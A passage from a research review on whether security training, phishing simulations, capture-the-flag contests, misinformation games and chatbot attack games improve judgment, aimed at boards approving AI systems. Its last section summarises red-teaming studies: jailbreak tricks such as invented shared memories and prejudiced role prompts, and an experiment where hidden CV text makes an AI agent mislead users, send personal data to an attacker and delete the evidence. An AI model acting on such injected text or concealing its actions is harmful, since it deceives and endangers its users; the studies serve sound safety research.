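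Only about 9,000 of the roughly 15,800 people in the four trained groups ever saw a lesson, and most of them closed it immediately. There were 15,332 sessions in all, or about one per person in eight months. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is therefore the effect of running the training program, and the effect of paying attention to a lesson could be much larger.

The same trial provides some evidence on that, but it is not very reliable. Among staff assigned interactive lessons, those who finished at least one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who finished none. Among staff assigned pages to read, finishing one made no detectable difference, and each additional page finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

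Self-selection could explain both results. People who finish a lesson voluntarily may already be more careful, and anyone who finished several lessons must have failed several tests. Ho and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier failures. They also argue that if finishers did better only because they were more careful, those who finished a lesson that was just a page to read should also have done better, and they did not. This argument is reasonable but assumes that the same sort of person finished both kinds of lesson. Employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson but only had to click at the bottom of a page to finish the other kind, so perhaps only the most careful employees finished the interactive ones.

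Tóth and colleagues made their training mandatory because Lain and colleagues had tested only voluntary training. But the controlled evidence for making training mandatory is weak. In the Swiss trial, some employees had to take a course after failing twice, and they did no better afterwards than similar employees with voluntary training or none. Few people fail twice, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. At UC San Diego Health, all staff had to take a security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month were about as likely to fall for a fake email as those who were overdue to retake it.

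### A warning copied to the boss

If hardly anyone reads the lessons, any benefit must come from something else. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* tests whether failing a simulation helps by reminding people that phishing exists. One group in the trial got no training page. Members who failed instead received an email from the IT department the next morning, saying that a second failure would mean a mandatory course.

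Of the people who failed at least once, 14.0% failed two tests and 1.5% failed all three. The email did at least as well as the training page, and people who got it clicked on fewer links than those who saw the page. A group that got both did no better than a group that got only one.

The researchers conclude that embedded training works by reminding people, and that its content adds nothing. The first claim is less well supported than the second, because their email was also a threat, copied to the employee's manager, while members of the control group never learned that they had failed. The trial can't show whether a friendly reminder without a threat would have worked, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test reminders alone.

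They also interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Almost all who remembered the training page had not read it, because they were busy or had closed it once they realized it was a test. The few who had read it said they already knew the advice. One person who had clicked on all three links explained, "That's just my way of working." Many said it was the regular reminder that helped. The interviewees had volunteered from about 200 people invited, so they may have been unusually well disposed toward the exercise.

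A fading reminder could also explain why the two trials by Lain's teams had different results. In the Swiss trial, emails arrived at least two weeks apart. In the earlier trial, eight emails were spread over 15 months, about one every two months, and people may have stopped being alert long before the next one. This might explain why trained staff in the earlier trial did no better than untrained staff, but not why they did worse.

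The trial's results on timing are also useful to organizers of other kinds of adversarial play. Embedded training is based on the idea that people learn best right after a mistake. Another group in the Swiss trial learned of their failure only the next morning, from an email that linked to the training, and their managers made sure they took it. They did as well as those who saw the training page immediately. Timing may therefore matter less than the idea suggests, although pressure from managers could have made up for the delay.

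The company also promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email. They reported no more of them than anyone else.

### Feeling safe after being fooled

Lain and colleagues suggest that a false sense of security explains their strange result. An employee makes a mistake, nothing bad happens, and a page from the company appears. The employee may become complacent after this near miss, concluding that the company caught the attack or that its defenses will catch the next one.

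At the end of the trial, Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants and received 151 complete replies. They asked how participants had felt when they saw the training page, and included a screenshot as a reminder. The possible answers included embarrassed, concerned, uninterested and "Safe. I felt that the organization is protecting me online." Among those who remembered the page, 43% chose the "safe" answer. When asked later in the questionnaire whether their attitude toward suspicious emails had changed, 40% said they felt the company was protecting them from bad emails.

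Those percentages probably describe very few people. About a quarter of the participants failed at least one test, and only half of those would have seen the page. If the 151 respondents were typical, about 19 had seen it, and 43% of 19 is about eight people. The questionnaire also can't show that feeling safe led anyone to click. Lain and colleagues don't report whether the people who felt safe were the ones who failed again. They also leave open whether staff misunderstood the page or already trusted the company's defenses too much.

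The second possibility has some support. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review, cites a 2014 study by Deanna Caputo and others in which employees said they behaved differently at work than at home. They believed they were safer at work because the company had security staff, firewalls and antivirus software. Employees who believe this would feel protected with or without a training page, so the belief can't explain why the trained half did worse unless the page strengthened it.

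The interviews in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* provide better evidence that some people misunderstand the exercise. One employee had taken the training page for "a specific feature that was developed by IT to protect us". Some employees were overconfident in a different way, thinking that real phishing almost never reached them at work and that failing a test had few consequences. One was sure they had never received a real phishing email at work, although they had fallen for two of the three fake ones. Another said "I was actually 100% sure" that two of the emails were bad, but had opened them anyway.

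There is good evidence that the training page in the 15-month trial did harm, but only suggestive evidence about why. Such training does not always do harm, since trained staff at UC San Diego Health did slightly better overall. If the cause is a false sense of security, a simple remedy is for the page or the facilitator to tell employees plainly that nothing protected them and that a real attacker would now have their password.

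### What worked better than training

Lain and colleagues also tested warnings on top of some of the fake emails, which said that the message looked suspicious. Employees took a dangerous action on about 7.6% of the emails without a warning, 2.5% of those with a short warning and 2.3% of those with a warning that listed reasons for suspicion. The short warning prevented about two-thirds of the failures, while the training page in the same trial was associated with more failures.

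This comparison makes the warning look somewhat more effective than it is. The company put warnings on its own fake emails but not on suspicious mail from outside, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. The fake emails also could not change in response to the warnings, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for wording that did not trigger them.

A few alert employees can also protect the rest by reporting an attack. In the same trial, about 10% of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes of its delivery. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the group. Their courses did not significantly change that share. A director who looks only at the click rate would miss this protection.

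### Are executives any different?

These trials don't show whether senior people learn more from being fooled than other staff do. Lain and colleagues analyzed failures by age, gender and type of computer use, but not by rank. Employees who spent the day in a single specialized program, such as the sales software in a shop, were most at risk. People in their fifties failed more often than people in their twenties or those over 60. Lain and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which more senior people were harder to fool, but that finding doesn't show whether senior people benefit more from training. Tóth and colleagues did not analyze results by employee characteristics.

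Simulated phishing can fool senior people. Rapid7's *What You Can Learn from Our Successful Simulated Phishing Attack* (2019) describes an event for 60 chief executives, where the company targeted the guests with fake emails and 45 of them fell for at least one. Rapid7 sells phishing training, and it tailored the attacks using personal details, so the 75% failure rate is not comparable with the rates in the trials. The company also didn't compare the executives' behavior before and after, so although the demonstration may have made a strong impression, it can't show that they became better at judging emails, let alone AI projects.

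### From clicks to decisions

Clicking on a phishing link is mostly a lapse of attention by people who know the signs. A director deciding whether to approve an AI system has papers to read, colleagues to ask and usually several days to think, so a similar lapse is unlikely to cause a bad approval. Training that fails to change how people handle email could therefore still teach them something useful about what to ask a vendor.

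One controlled trial supports the view that attention is the main problem. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which summarizes earlier field experiments, describes a 2017 study in which Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher tested 355 students, faculty and staff at a university. Some received training based on mindfulness techniques, some learned more rules for spotting phishing, and some got no training. Ten days later, they received a fake email asking for their university password. The mindfulness group was less susceptible than either of the other groups. Whether the training used pictures or plain text made no significant difference.

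A lower click rate may also reflect only a change in response bias. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* cites a 2010 study by Sheng and others suggesting that awareness training can also make people less willing to click on legitimate links. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, staff reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the trial, and 3,531 of these were false alarms about harmless emails. An automatic filter dealt with most of the reports with little effort. An executive who raises false alarms about AI proposals as often has no such filter, and each one could delay or stop a useful project.

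The amount of training differs just as much. A typical lesson at UC San Diego Health lasted less than 10 seconds, while an executive session might last two hours, with a facilitator and time to discuss what happened. The small effects in these trials are therefore weak evidence that such a session would fail. They are better evidence against sending executives a fake attack, showing them a page of advice when they fall for it and expecting them to learn from it.

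## Classroom and laboratory experiments with security games

Most staff who failed a phishing simulation at work closed the lesson within seconds, so the workplace trials are little help in judging how training affects people who pay attention. Students in a class and volunteers in an experiment usually do the whole exercise. Experiments with them suggest that security games fairly reliably make players feel more capable. Gains in knowledge and skill are less consistent, and many researchers never measured them.

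The most thorough evidence comes from games in which players spread misinformation to learn how to resist it. These games are the closest tested parallel to learning about AI defenses by attacking a chatbot. Psychologists disagree about whether the games improve players' judgment or only make them more suspicious.

### Capture-the-flag contests in courses

Few teachers who use CTFs have compared them with another way of teaching the same material. Vykopal and colleagues had no comparison group in their Singapore course, and only 37 of the 120 students agreed to have their results studied. They could therefore check only whether students who did well in the games also did well elsewhere. The correlation between total game score and exam mark was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

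The games may have been too easy to finish. Students had more than three weeks for each assignment and most hints were free, so the median student got full marks on both. Including the optional bonus tasks raised the correlation between game scores and exam marks to 0.49.

Some students also seem to have copied. Six of them captured a total of 11 flags without downloading the files they needed to analyze. In seven cases a student solved a task in under a minute, although the researchers estimated an expert would need at least 75 seconds. Three students admitted using other people's flags.

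In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe an international CTF in which teams use AI models to solve the tasks. They argue that no one can tell from a flag alone whether the person or the model did the work, so they award points for a flag only if the team also submits a record of how it got it. An organizer who wants to know what an executive learned from a CTF would need a similar record.

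Beginners are the most likely to fall behind, and most executives would be beginners. Vykopal and colleagues cite earlier research that gives three reasons: the tasks are often too hard, some are deliberately vague, and the only feedback is whether a flag is right. Hints did not solve this in Singapore, where students often needed a day or more to finish a task after opening a hint.

Thirteen of the 16 students who answered a survey afterwards preferred the games to ordinary homework, though the 21 participants who did not answer may have enjoyed them less. One of the two who preferred ordinary homework felt they hadn't learned much.

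*Capture the Flag for Team Construction in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares a course with and without a CTF. Students rated their agreement with four statements, such as that their understanding of team processes had improved, and average agreement was higher on all four when the course included the CTF. But these are students' opinions of their own learning, and they may give higher ratings to a course they enjoyed. Vykopal and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Kees Leune and Salvatore Petrilli that reported stronger practical skills after a two-week CTF, but it had only ten students.

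CTFs may also teach the wrong things for a board. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Valdemar Švábenský and others, which found that CTFs concentrate on technical subjects such as cryptography and network security and often neglect the human side. The paper adds that most contests last only 24 to 48 hours, after which the organizers usually take the tasks down. Players then can't easily return to the tasks they failed, which are probably the ones they would learn most from.

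### A phishing game and a quiz

Rahartomo, Ghaleb and Ghafari (2025), in *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning*, tested what people could do after playing a phishing game. Players act as a security consultant who helps victims of fake websites, text messages and targeted emails, sometimes under a time limit. The researchers randomly assigned 28 volunteers, aged 13 to 55, to two groups of 14. One group could play as often as they liked for two weeks, and the other did nothing. Both groups then took a ten-question phishing quiz from Google. Players answered 85.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for non-players.

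This is a difference of 24 percentage points between two groups. The paper describes it as a 24% increase in awareness, but nobody took the quiz before the game, so the study couldn't measure an increase. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 34 points.

What the players learned is less clear. Rahartomo and colleagues give only total scores, so some of the gain could come from players calling more messages phishing, whether or not they were. Two weeks with any phishing material might have worked as well as the game. The groups also differed slightly in timing, since the non-players took the quiz a week later than the players.

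The effect is also far larger than the 1.7-point effect of training at UC San Diego Health. One likely reason is that people taking a phishing quiz know to look for phishing, while people answering work email are thinking about something else.

The reported 30% rise in confidence is much weaker evidence. Before the game, all 28 people rated their confidence from "not at all" to "very confident". Afterwards, only the players answered, and they rated their agreement with the statement "You are now confident in identifying phishing attempts." This wording encourages agreement, and the other group gave no second answer for comparison.

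The experiment also doesn't show whether players became more confident than their skill justified. All of them ended up at least moderately confident, which doesn't seem unreasonable for people who got 86% of the quiz right. The researchers could have tested this by asking each player to predict their score.

### Confidence without knowledge

Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *EduSOC*, measured knowledge and confidence in the same people. They built a simulated security operations center, the office where analysts watch an organization's systems for attacks. For about 90 minutes, small groups of students sorted a stream of alerts into real incidents and false alarms. The students could question AI characters that played other departments and were instructed to point to evidence without giving away the answer. Fifty students took the same ten-question quiz before and after, and rated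 their ability to investigate, prioritize and justify decisions.

| Students | Number | Quiz score out of 10, before | After | Self-efficacy out of 5, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management undergraduates | 11 | 7.18 | 7.27 | 3.02 | 3.64 |
| IT and management undergraduates | 20 | 6.60 | 6.90 | 3.14 | 3.51 |
| Security postgraduates | 19 | 6.00 | 7.95 | 3.29 | 3.56 |

All three groups became more confident, but only the postgraduates showed a measurable gain in knowledge. The management students, who most resemble executives, gained the most confidence but almost no knowledge.

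There were only 11 management students, so part of this pattern could be luck. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the postgraduates did learn more than the management students, but the difference in confidence gained could easily be chance. There was no comparison group, so some improvement might have come from seeing the quiz twice. But the undergraduates also saw it twice and hardly improved, so repetition is a poor explanation for the postgraduates' two-point gain.

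The management students' confidence ratings rose from the middle of the scale to slightly above it, without any sign that their knowledge had increased. That is worrying, but the students were not necessarily overconfident at the end, because they may have underrated themselves at first. Higgins and colleagues suggest that less experienced students may need more guidance.

The simulation could support a better test than the published evaluation, which covers only the quiz and the surveys. Each group of students submitted a verdict on an alert and a confidence level, and the software records which alerts were real. With enough alerts, these data could be used to calculate both discrimination and calibration.

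Evaluations of much larger exercises can measure skill even less. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise on a realistic network of 46 machines. Six teams each defended the network in three attack scenarios, two run by human experts and one by an AI system the researchers had built. The day after the exercise, participants answered a questionnaire on how much they had learned, how engaged they had been, and how believable and challenging each scenario was. Of 129 people who had faced the AI's attacks, 75 gave usable replies.

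They rated the AI's scenarios and the experts' almost identically on all four, although attackers took over 11 and 28 machines in the experts' scenarios and only three and four in the AI's. Tung and colleagues conclude that simpler attacks may be enough for training. Another possibility is that participants couldn't judge their own learning precisely enough to notice a real difference. Nobody tested what participants could do afterwards, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, an organizer who compares executive workshops by their feedback forms can't tell from similar ratings whether the workshops taught equally well.

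### Learning to resist lies by telling them

A game of Bad News takes about 15 minutes. Players lose if they run out of credibility, and they earn a badge for each of six techniques, including impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. The game is based on psychological inoculation, the theory that a weak dose of manipulation prepares people to resist the real thing, much as a vaccine does.

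Psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden published the first large test in 2019. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after the game. Players seemed to become warier only of false news. Their ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.3 standard deviations, while their ratings of the two true items changed by at most 0.04.

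This evidence is less convincing because the researchers made up the false items, so nobody could have seen them before, while the true ones came from major news events. A player who grew suspicious of anything unfamiliar would have lowered their ratings of the false items but not the true ones. Seabrooke and colleagues add that players already rated the true items near the top of the scale before the game. A test of executives would have the same flaw if it used invented unsafe systems and famous safe ones.

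Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from this paper and four others, including one on Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. They wanted to separate discrimination from response bias, here a general readiness to call news unreliable.

They treated each point on the rating scale in turn as the cutoff for accepting a headline. For each cutoff, they calculated H, the share of true headlines that a player accepted, and F, the share of false headlines that the player accepted. They then plotted H against F and used the area under the curve to measure discrimination. This area equals the probability that the player rates a random true headline above a random false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a player who is guessing and 1 for a player who discriminates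 perfectly.

For response bias they used this index:

B″ = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The index runs from −1, for a player who accepts every headline, to +1, for a player who rejects every one. A player who accepts 80% of true headlines and 20% of false ones scores 0. If that player becomes warier and accepts 60% of true headlines and 10% of false ones, the index rises to 0.71.

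| Experiment | People | Area under the curve, before | After | Shift toward rejecting headlines, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Comparison group for the 2020 experiment | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Bad News, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| Bad News, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
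| Go Viral!, 2021, second study | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Comparison group for the Go Viral! study | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

In every experiment in the table, the games made players clearly more suspicious, but their ability to tell genuine items from deceptive ones improved little or not at all. In the 2020 experiment, out of every 100 pairs of one true and one false headline, players would have ranked two more pairs correctly, compared with a gain of one pair in the comparison group.

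The Go Viral! study is probably not an exception. Discrimination rose by 0.59 standard deviations among people who played the game, but it also rose by 0.46 in the comparison group, which played Tetris. Tetris teaches nothing about COVID-19, and Seabrooke and colleagues think the choice of headlines probably explains the Tetris group's gain.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that general suspicion can be harmful. In their example, someone who rejects good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may do more damage than someone who believes that 5G towers cause the disease. Seabrooke and colleagues add that most of the news people see is true, so even a slight loss of trust in true news could outweigh the benefit of rejecting more false news.

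The 2020 experiment is also the clearest case of confidence growing more than skill. *Good News about Bad News* reports that players became more confident in their own judgments, but only if they changed their ratings in the right direction. That meant trusting false headlines less, which players who had simply become more suspicious in general would also have done.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why playing the attacker might not improve judgment. The game teaches players to recognize false news but teaches little about recognizing true news, and they need both skills to tell the two apart. The techniques it teaches also appear in honest reporting, since reputable newspapers can be polarizing. People also seem to judge headlines largely by intuition, which a list of rules may not improve. The first two reasons would apply equally to a jailbreak game that showed players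 only defenses that fail.

### The designers' reply

Some of the researchers behind Bad News, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, have looked for ways to fix the problem. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added feedback exercises after the game. In an experiment with 2,558 people, according to figures in Seabrooke and colleagues, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with the exercises and fell by 0.05 without them, while suspicion rose by 0.16 with them and by 0.35 without. The exercises roughly halved the rise in suspicion, but the gain in discrimination was tiny.

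Van der Linden and others then challenged the criticism in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Like the critics, they separated discrimination from response bias. Both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

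The two sides disagree less about discrimination than they appear to. Almost all the effects of Bad News that Seabrooke and colleagues list are slightly above zero, but most are too small to detect in a single experiment. Pooling many such results can reveal a small but real gain. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain. It may be partly because the pooled analysis includes videos, which could affect people differently from a game in which they play the attacker.

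In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford praises the new analysis for its open data and preregistration, and says it moved him partway back toward believing that inoculation works. His main concern is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines with obvious signs of manipulation that real misinformation lacks, more experiments like them wouldn't correct it. Stafford also points to a 2024 study by Emma Hoes and others, who collected their own data and found that people became more skeptical but no better at telling true from false.

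An older meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covers 42 studies, many of which did not use games. It also found better discrimination overall, but Seabrooke and colleagues note that, in the studies it shares with the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news.

Bad News itself may make players slightly better at telling reliable news from misleading news, but a large improvement is unlikely. There is better evidence that the game makes players more suspicious, and most of that evidence comes from the designers' own experiments.

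### Who played, and how researchers tested them

None of these studies tested executives or directors. The CTF and EduSOC players were students, and the misinformation researchers mostly used paid volunteers or people who had found the game themselves. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) used a sample of 2,188 people recruited through the Bad News website. Visitors who choose to play such a game and then answer a survey may already be more interested in spotting manipulation than executives whose company has booked a workshop.

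Most researchers also tested people straight after play, as in 35 of the 42 studies in the older meta-analysis. EduSOC had no later test either. A board may not vote on an AI system until months after a workshop, and these results can't show how much its members would remember by then.

The comparison groups are another weakness. Tetris controls for the passing of time and for taking the test twice, but Tetris players see no misinformation, so a difference between the groups could come from seeing examples rather than from playing the attacker. Seabrooke and colleagues recommend giving the comparison group the same material and game elements, without the training. For a jailbreak game, that could mean having some executives watch a recording of others' attacks.

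Researchers often evaluate games they designed themselves, as with Bad News, EduSOC and the phishing game. They choose the test items, the comparison group and the outcomes to report, though this doesn't make their results wrong. The critics have a stake as well. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) tested their own training method, in which people practice sorting true and false news and get feedback. One of their comparison groups played Bad News, which had no detectable effect on players' ability to tell true news from false.

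Cohen, Bitton and colleagues (2023), in *ConGISATA*, avoided two of these weaknesses, although they too tested their own game. Of the ten earlier security awareness projects they list, nine relied on questionnaires and only one used simulated attacks. Their game ran for five weeks on the phones of 70 people. Software on each phone checked everyday habits, such as whether the owner used a lock screen, and the researchers sent fake attacks at unpredictable times. Players gained or lost points based on what they actually did, and could read advice on their weak spots.

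A comparison group received articles chosen to address the mistakes they made in the fake attacks. The players improved more than this group on almost every habit the researchers tracked, and the game also helped them deal with the fake attacks. This is better evidence of a change in behavior than a quiz can give. But the software measured these habits while the game was still rewarding them, so the players may have returned to their old habits when the points stopped.

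## Studies of people who attack AI systems or are deceived by them

Only a few researchers have studied what happens to people who attack an AI system or are deceived by one. The attackers in these studies were surprised at how easily their attacks on a chatbot succeeded, and many said they would be more careful. Most people who worked with a compromised AI agent did not notice the attack, and they often trusted AI more afterwards. None of the researchers tested whether participants became better at judging AI risk.

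### What surprised the attackers

In *Cracking Aegis*, Fu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 22 people play a game of the same name, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Players investigate an abandoned nuclear research lab guarded by an AI called Aegis. They pose as the lab's missing chief scientist and try to talk Aegis into giving up passwords, surveillance footage and other private information. The average player needed 34 rounds of dialogue. The most common trick was to make up shared memories, which 19 players did 77 times in all. One asked whether Aegis remembered a pink Mini Cooper with Hello Kitty stickers. Others claimed to be injured, flattered Aegis or threatened to cut off its power.

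In interviews right after the game, many players compared their tricks with real scams, such as calls about made-up hospital bills. Several planned to choose better passwords or to tell AI tools less about themselves. Two realized that they had put details of their own lives into the stories they told Aegis, which a briefing could hardly have taught them.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans to attack commercial chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. All 20 were students or graduates of universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as inferior, and their task was to make the chatbot express that stereotype. Each person had 45 minutes. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. The most popular method was to give the chatbot a prejudiced role, such as a sarcastic member of a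 hiring panel. Most people failed at first but improved quickly after their first success.

One participant said that AI risks they had vaguely heard about in the media had turned into "concrete, visible threats". Another had expected the task to be impossible, and most were surprised at how readily the chatbot produced harmful answers. These interviews support the idea that attacking a chatbot makes its risks more vivid than hearing about them does.

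These two studies are weaker evidence that the attacks caused the change. Kim and colleagues first gave everyone a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, with real examples of discriminatory systems, and no group got only the lesson. Many participants had also joined because they wanted to learn about the hidden dangers of AI. Fu and colleagues asked their players "What new information did you learn about privacy through the game?", which assumes that the players had learned something. Fu's team acknowledges having no comparison group and no quantitative data. Neither team checked later whether anyone's behavior had changed.

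### What a win can teach wrongly

A surprising win is useful only if the system that lost is typical, but Fu and colleagues tuned Aegis to make a good game. Early testers said Aegis was too easy to persuade, so the team rewrote its instructions to make it more resistant. They also made sure that no player got completely stuck.

Kim and colleagues' participants attacked real products, so their 63% success rate is some evidence of how vulnerable those products are. But the participants judged their own success, and they were trying to get the products to produce offensive text. An executive who saw that result might wrongly expect a bank's customer service chatbot to reveal account details just as often.

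Some participants also misread the chatbot's insults as what Korean society secretly thinks of people like them. One said it felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me". But many of the insults came in reply to prompts that asked for prejudice. Such a reply shows that the model can produce a stereotype, but it is very poor evidence of how many people believe it. Executives could make a similar mistake if they got a chatbot to give out a customer's address and assumed it was real, when the model might have made it up.

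In Fu and colleagues' study, 22 people played the attacker in a game. Partway through, they received an urgent email with a suspicious link, and 14 clicked on it despite their experience as attackers. At least two of the 14 had recognized the email as suspicious but clicked because it was part of the game. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't played the attacker, so it couldn't show whether the game made people more or less likely to click.

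### The stress of attacking

Kim and colleagues measured the harm of their exercise more carefully than its benefits. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. Their distress rose by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. They also became more conscious of stigma and felt that others valued their group less, but their personal self-esteem did not change detectably.

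Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including shame, exhaustion and a pounding heart. This happened even though the team had turned away seven applicants who seemed at risk, and trained observers were watching for distress.

Getting a password out of a chatbot is unlikely to hurt an executive in this way. Much of the distress seems to have come from people reading insults about their own group, although the study had no comparison group to confirm this. The result is a good reason for organizers to choose the target of an attack carefully, because asking a board to make a chatbot produce sexist or racist text will probably be harder on some directors than on others.

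### Games that nobody has tested on their players

Designers of AI attack games often publish them without testing how they affect players. Valentim and colleagues wanted their arcade game Hacc-Man to raise players' awareness of risk, increase their self-efficacy, and collect the strategies they invent. The game records each player's prompts, age, gender and experience with language models, but those data serve only the third aim. To test the first two, the designers would have to ask players about AI risk and their own abilities before and after a session. They thought it reasonable to expect self-efficacy to increase, "even if only slightly", but no later study seems to have tested this.

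Hacc-Man's help button would be particularly worth testing. It shows players the instructions that the chatbot is supposed to follow, such as to act as a children's storyteller and never use profanity. Someone who reads those instructions and then gets the chatbot to swear has watched a simple defense fail, whereas without the button they would have seen only a chatbot misbehaving.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe two CTF challenges they built about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. They tried the challenges on students at Carnegie Mellon University and surveyed the players. They conclude that the challenges are an effective way to interest students in such attacks, but students can be interested in them without having good judgment about them.

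They also surveyed 12 professionals. Those with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning itself had no statistically significant link with concern. That would matter to a board that relies on its AI engineers to warn it about such attacks, but 12 people are far too few to confirm the pattern.

*Prompt Override* (Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis) and *Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describe two other games and also report no results on what players learn. *AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for schools, again without such results, but the platform includes a step that Hacc-Man lacks. Pupils first fool an image classifier, then add defenses to it, and then face a new attack adapted to those defenses. This should teach them about adaptive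 attackers more directly than winning a jailbreak game would.

Yocam and colleagues' own measurements show that a buyer who saw only the results of a simple attack would think the classifier they tested far sturdier than it is. They made tiny changes to test images and counted how many the classifier still labeled correctly. With changes of one size, the classifier labeled 19.7% correctly under a simple attack that altered each image in a single step, and 8.1% under a stronger one that took ten steps. With changes twice as large, the figures were 5.8% and 0.2%.

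### Office work with a compromised agent

The largest study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), looked at people deceived by AI systems. Its 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. On a platform called HAT-Lab, each participant did three of nine tasks with the help of an AI agent, a system that can read files and use other software on a person's behalf. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In one, participants chose the best job candidate, and hidden text in a CV made the agent inflate that candidate's qualifications. In another, the agent added $10 to one ride company's fare so that its rival looked cheaper. In a third, the agent emailed personal information to an attacker and then deleted the evidence.

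Each participant saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder with every answer, or an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Li and colleagues counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, then checked whether those participants could describe the attack.

Of the people who saw only the disclaimer, 8.6% noticed, and 2.7% described the attack correctly. Noticing rose to 20.0% with the reminders and 25.0% with the alerts, and 17.2% of those with alerts described the attack correctly. Li and colleagues' headline figure of 2.7% covers only the people given the weakest warning, not all 303.

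Li and colleagues also call these figures shares of participants, but the figures look more like shares of tasks. The overall rate of noticing was 14.1%, yet they count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. Both rates make sense if each person had three chances to notice one. Almost three-quarters of the participants missed every attack they faced.

People who missed an attack were not always careless. Someone comparing fares could have discovered the extra $10 only by looking up the price elsewhere. Most users also don't need to be able to describe an attack correctly. A manager who distrusted the agent's ranking and reread the CVs could have avoided a bad hire without knowing that one of them contained hidden text.

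A bigger problem is that every task included an attack, so the study can't show whether alerts made people better at telling attacks from normal activity or only more suspicious. Click counts in phishing trials have the same limitation. Some people in the alert group may have found only the alert itself unusual. The group's higher rate of correct descriptions is better evidence that alerts helped, unless the alerts gave away part of the answer.

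Alerts seemed to help most when people could easily check the agent's work. Noticing rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert when the agent wrote cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email.

This finding may rest on very few people, though. Li and colleagues say they assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their results list 183, 60 and 60. If the second set is right, about 20 people did each task with an alert, and 15% of 20 is three people.

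### Confidence was no guide

Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. Li and colleagues' comparison of this figure with the 2.7% who identified the attack exaggerates the participants' overconfidence, because the question was about errors and unexpected behavior in AI output, not hidden attacks. A person can be good at catching a chatbot's factual mistakes and still have no way of seeing invisible text in a CV.

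Comparing confident people with less confident ones is fairer. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison for confidence and nine other characteristics, including those in the table. The rates are close to the disclaimer group's 8.6%, so they probably come from that group alone.

| Characteristic | Attacks noticed by one group | Attacks noticed by the other | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
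| Confidence in spotting AI problems | Moderate or lower: 8.89% | High: 8.04% | No |
| How often they say they check AI output | Sometimes or less: 8.22% | Often or always: 8.26% | No |
| Trust in AI before the tasks | Moderate or lower: 8.21% | High: 8.33% | No |
| Earlier problems with AI | Yes or unsure: 9.52% | No: 5.04% | Yes |
| Age | 18 to 34: 9.43% | 35 or over: 5.49% | Yes |
| Education | Bachelor's degree or less: 10.68% | Master's degree or more: 4.64% | Yes |

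Neither confident people nor those who claimed to often check AI output noticed more than others did. A company therefore can't find its most alert directors by asking them how confident or careful they are.

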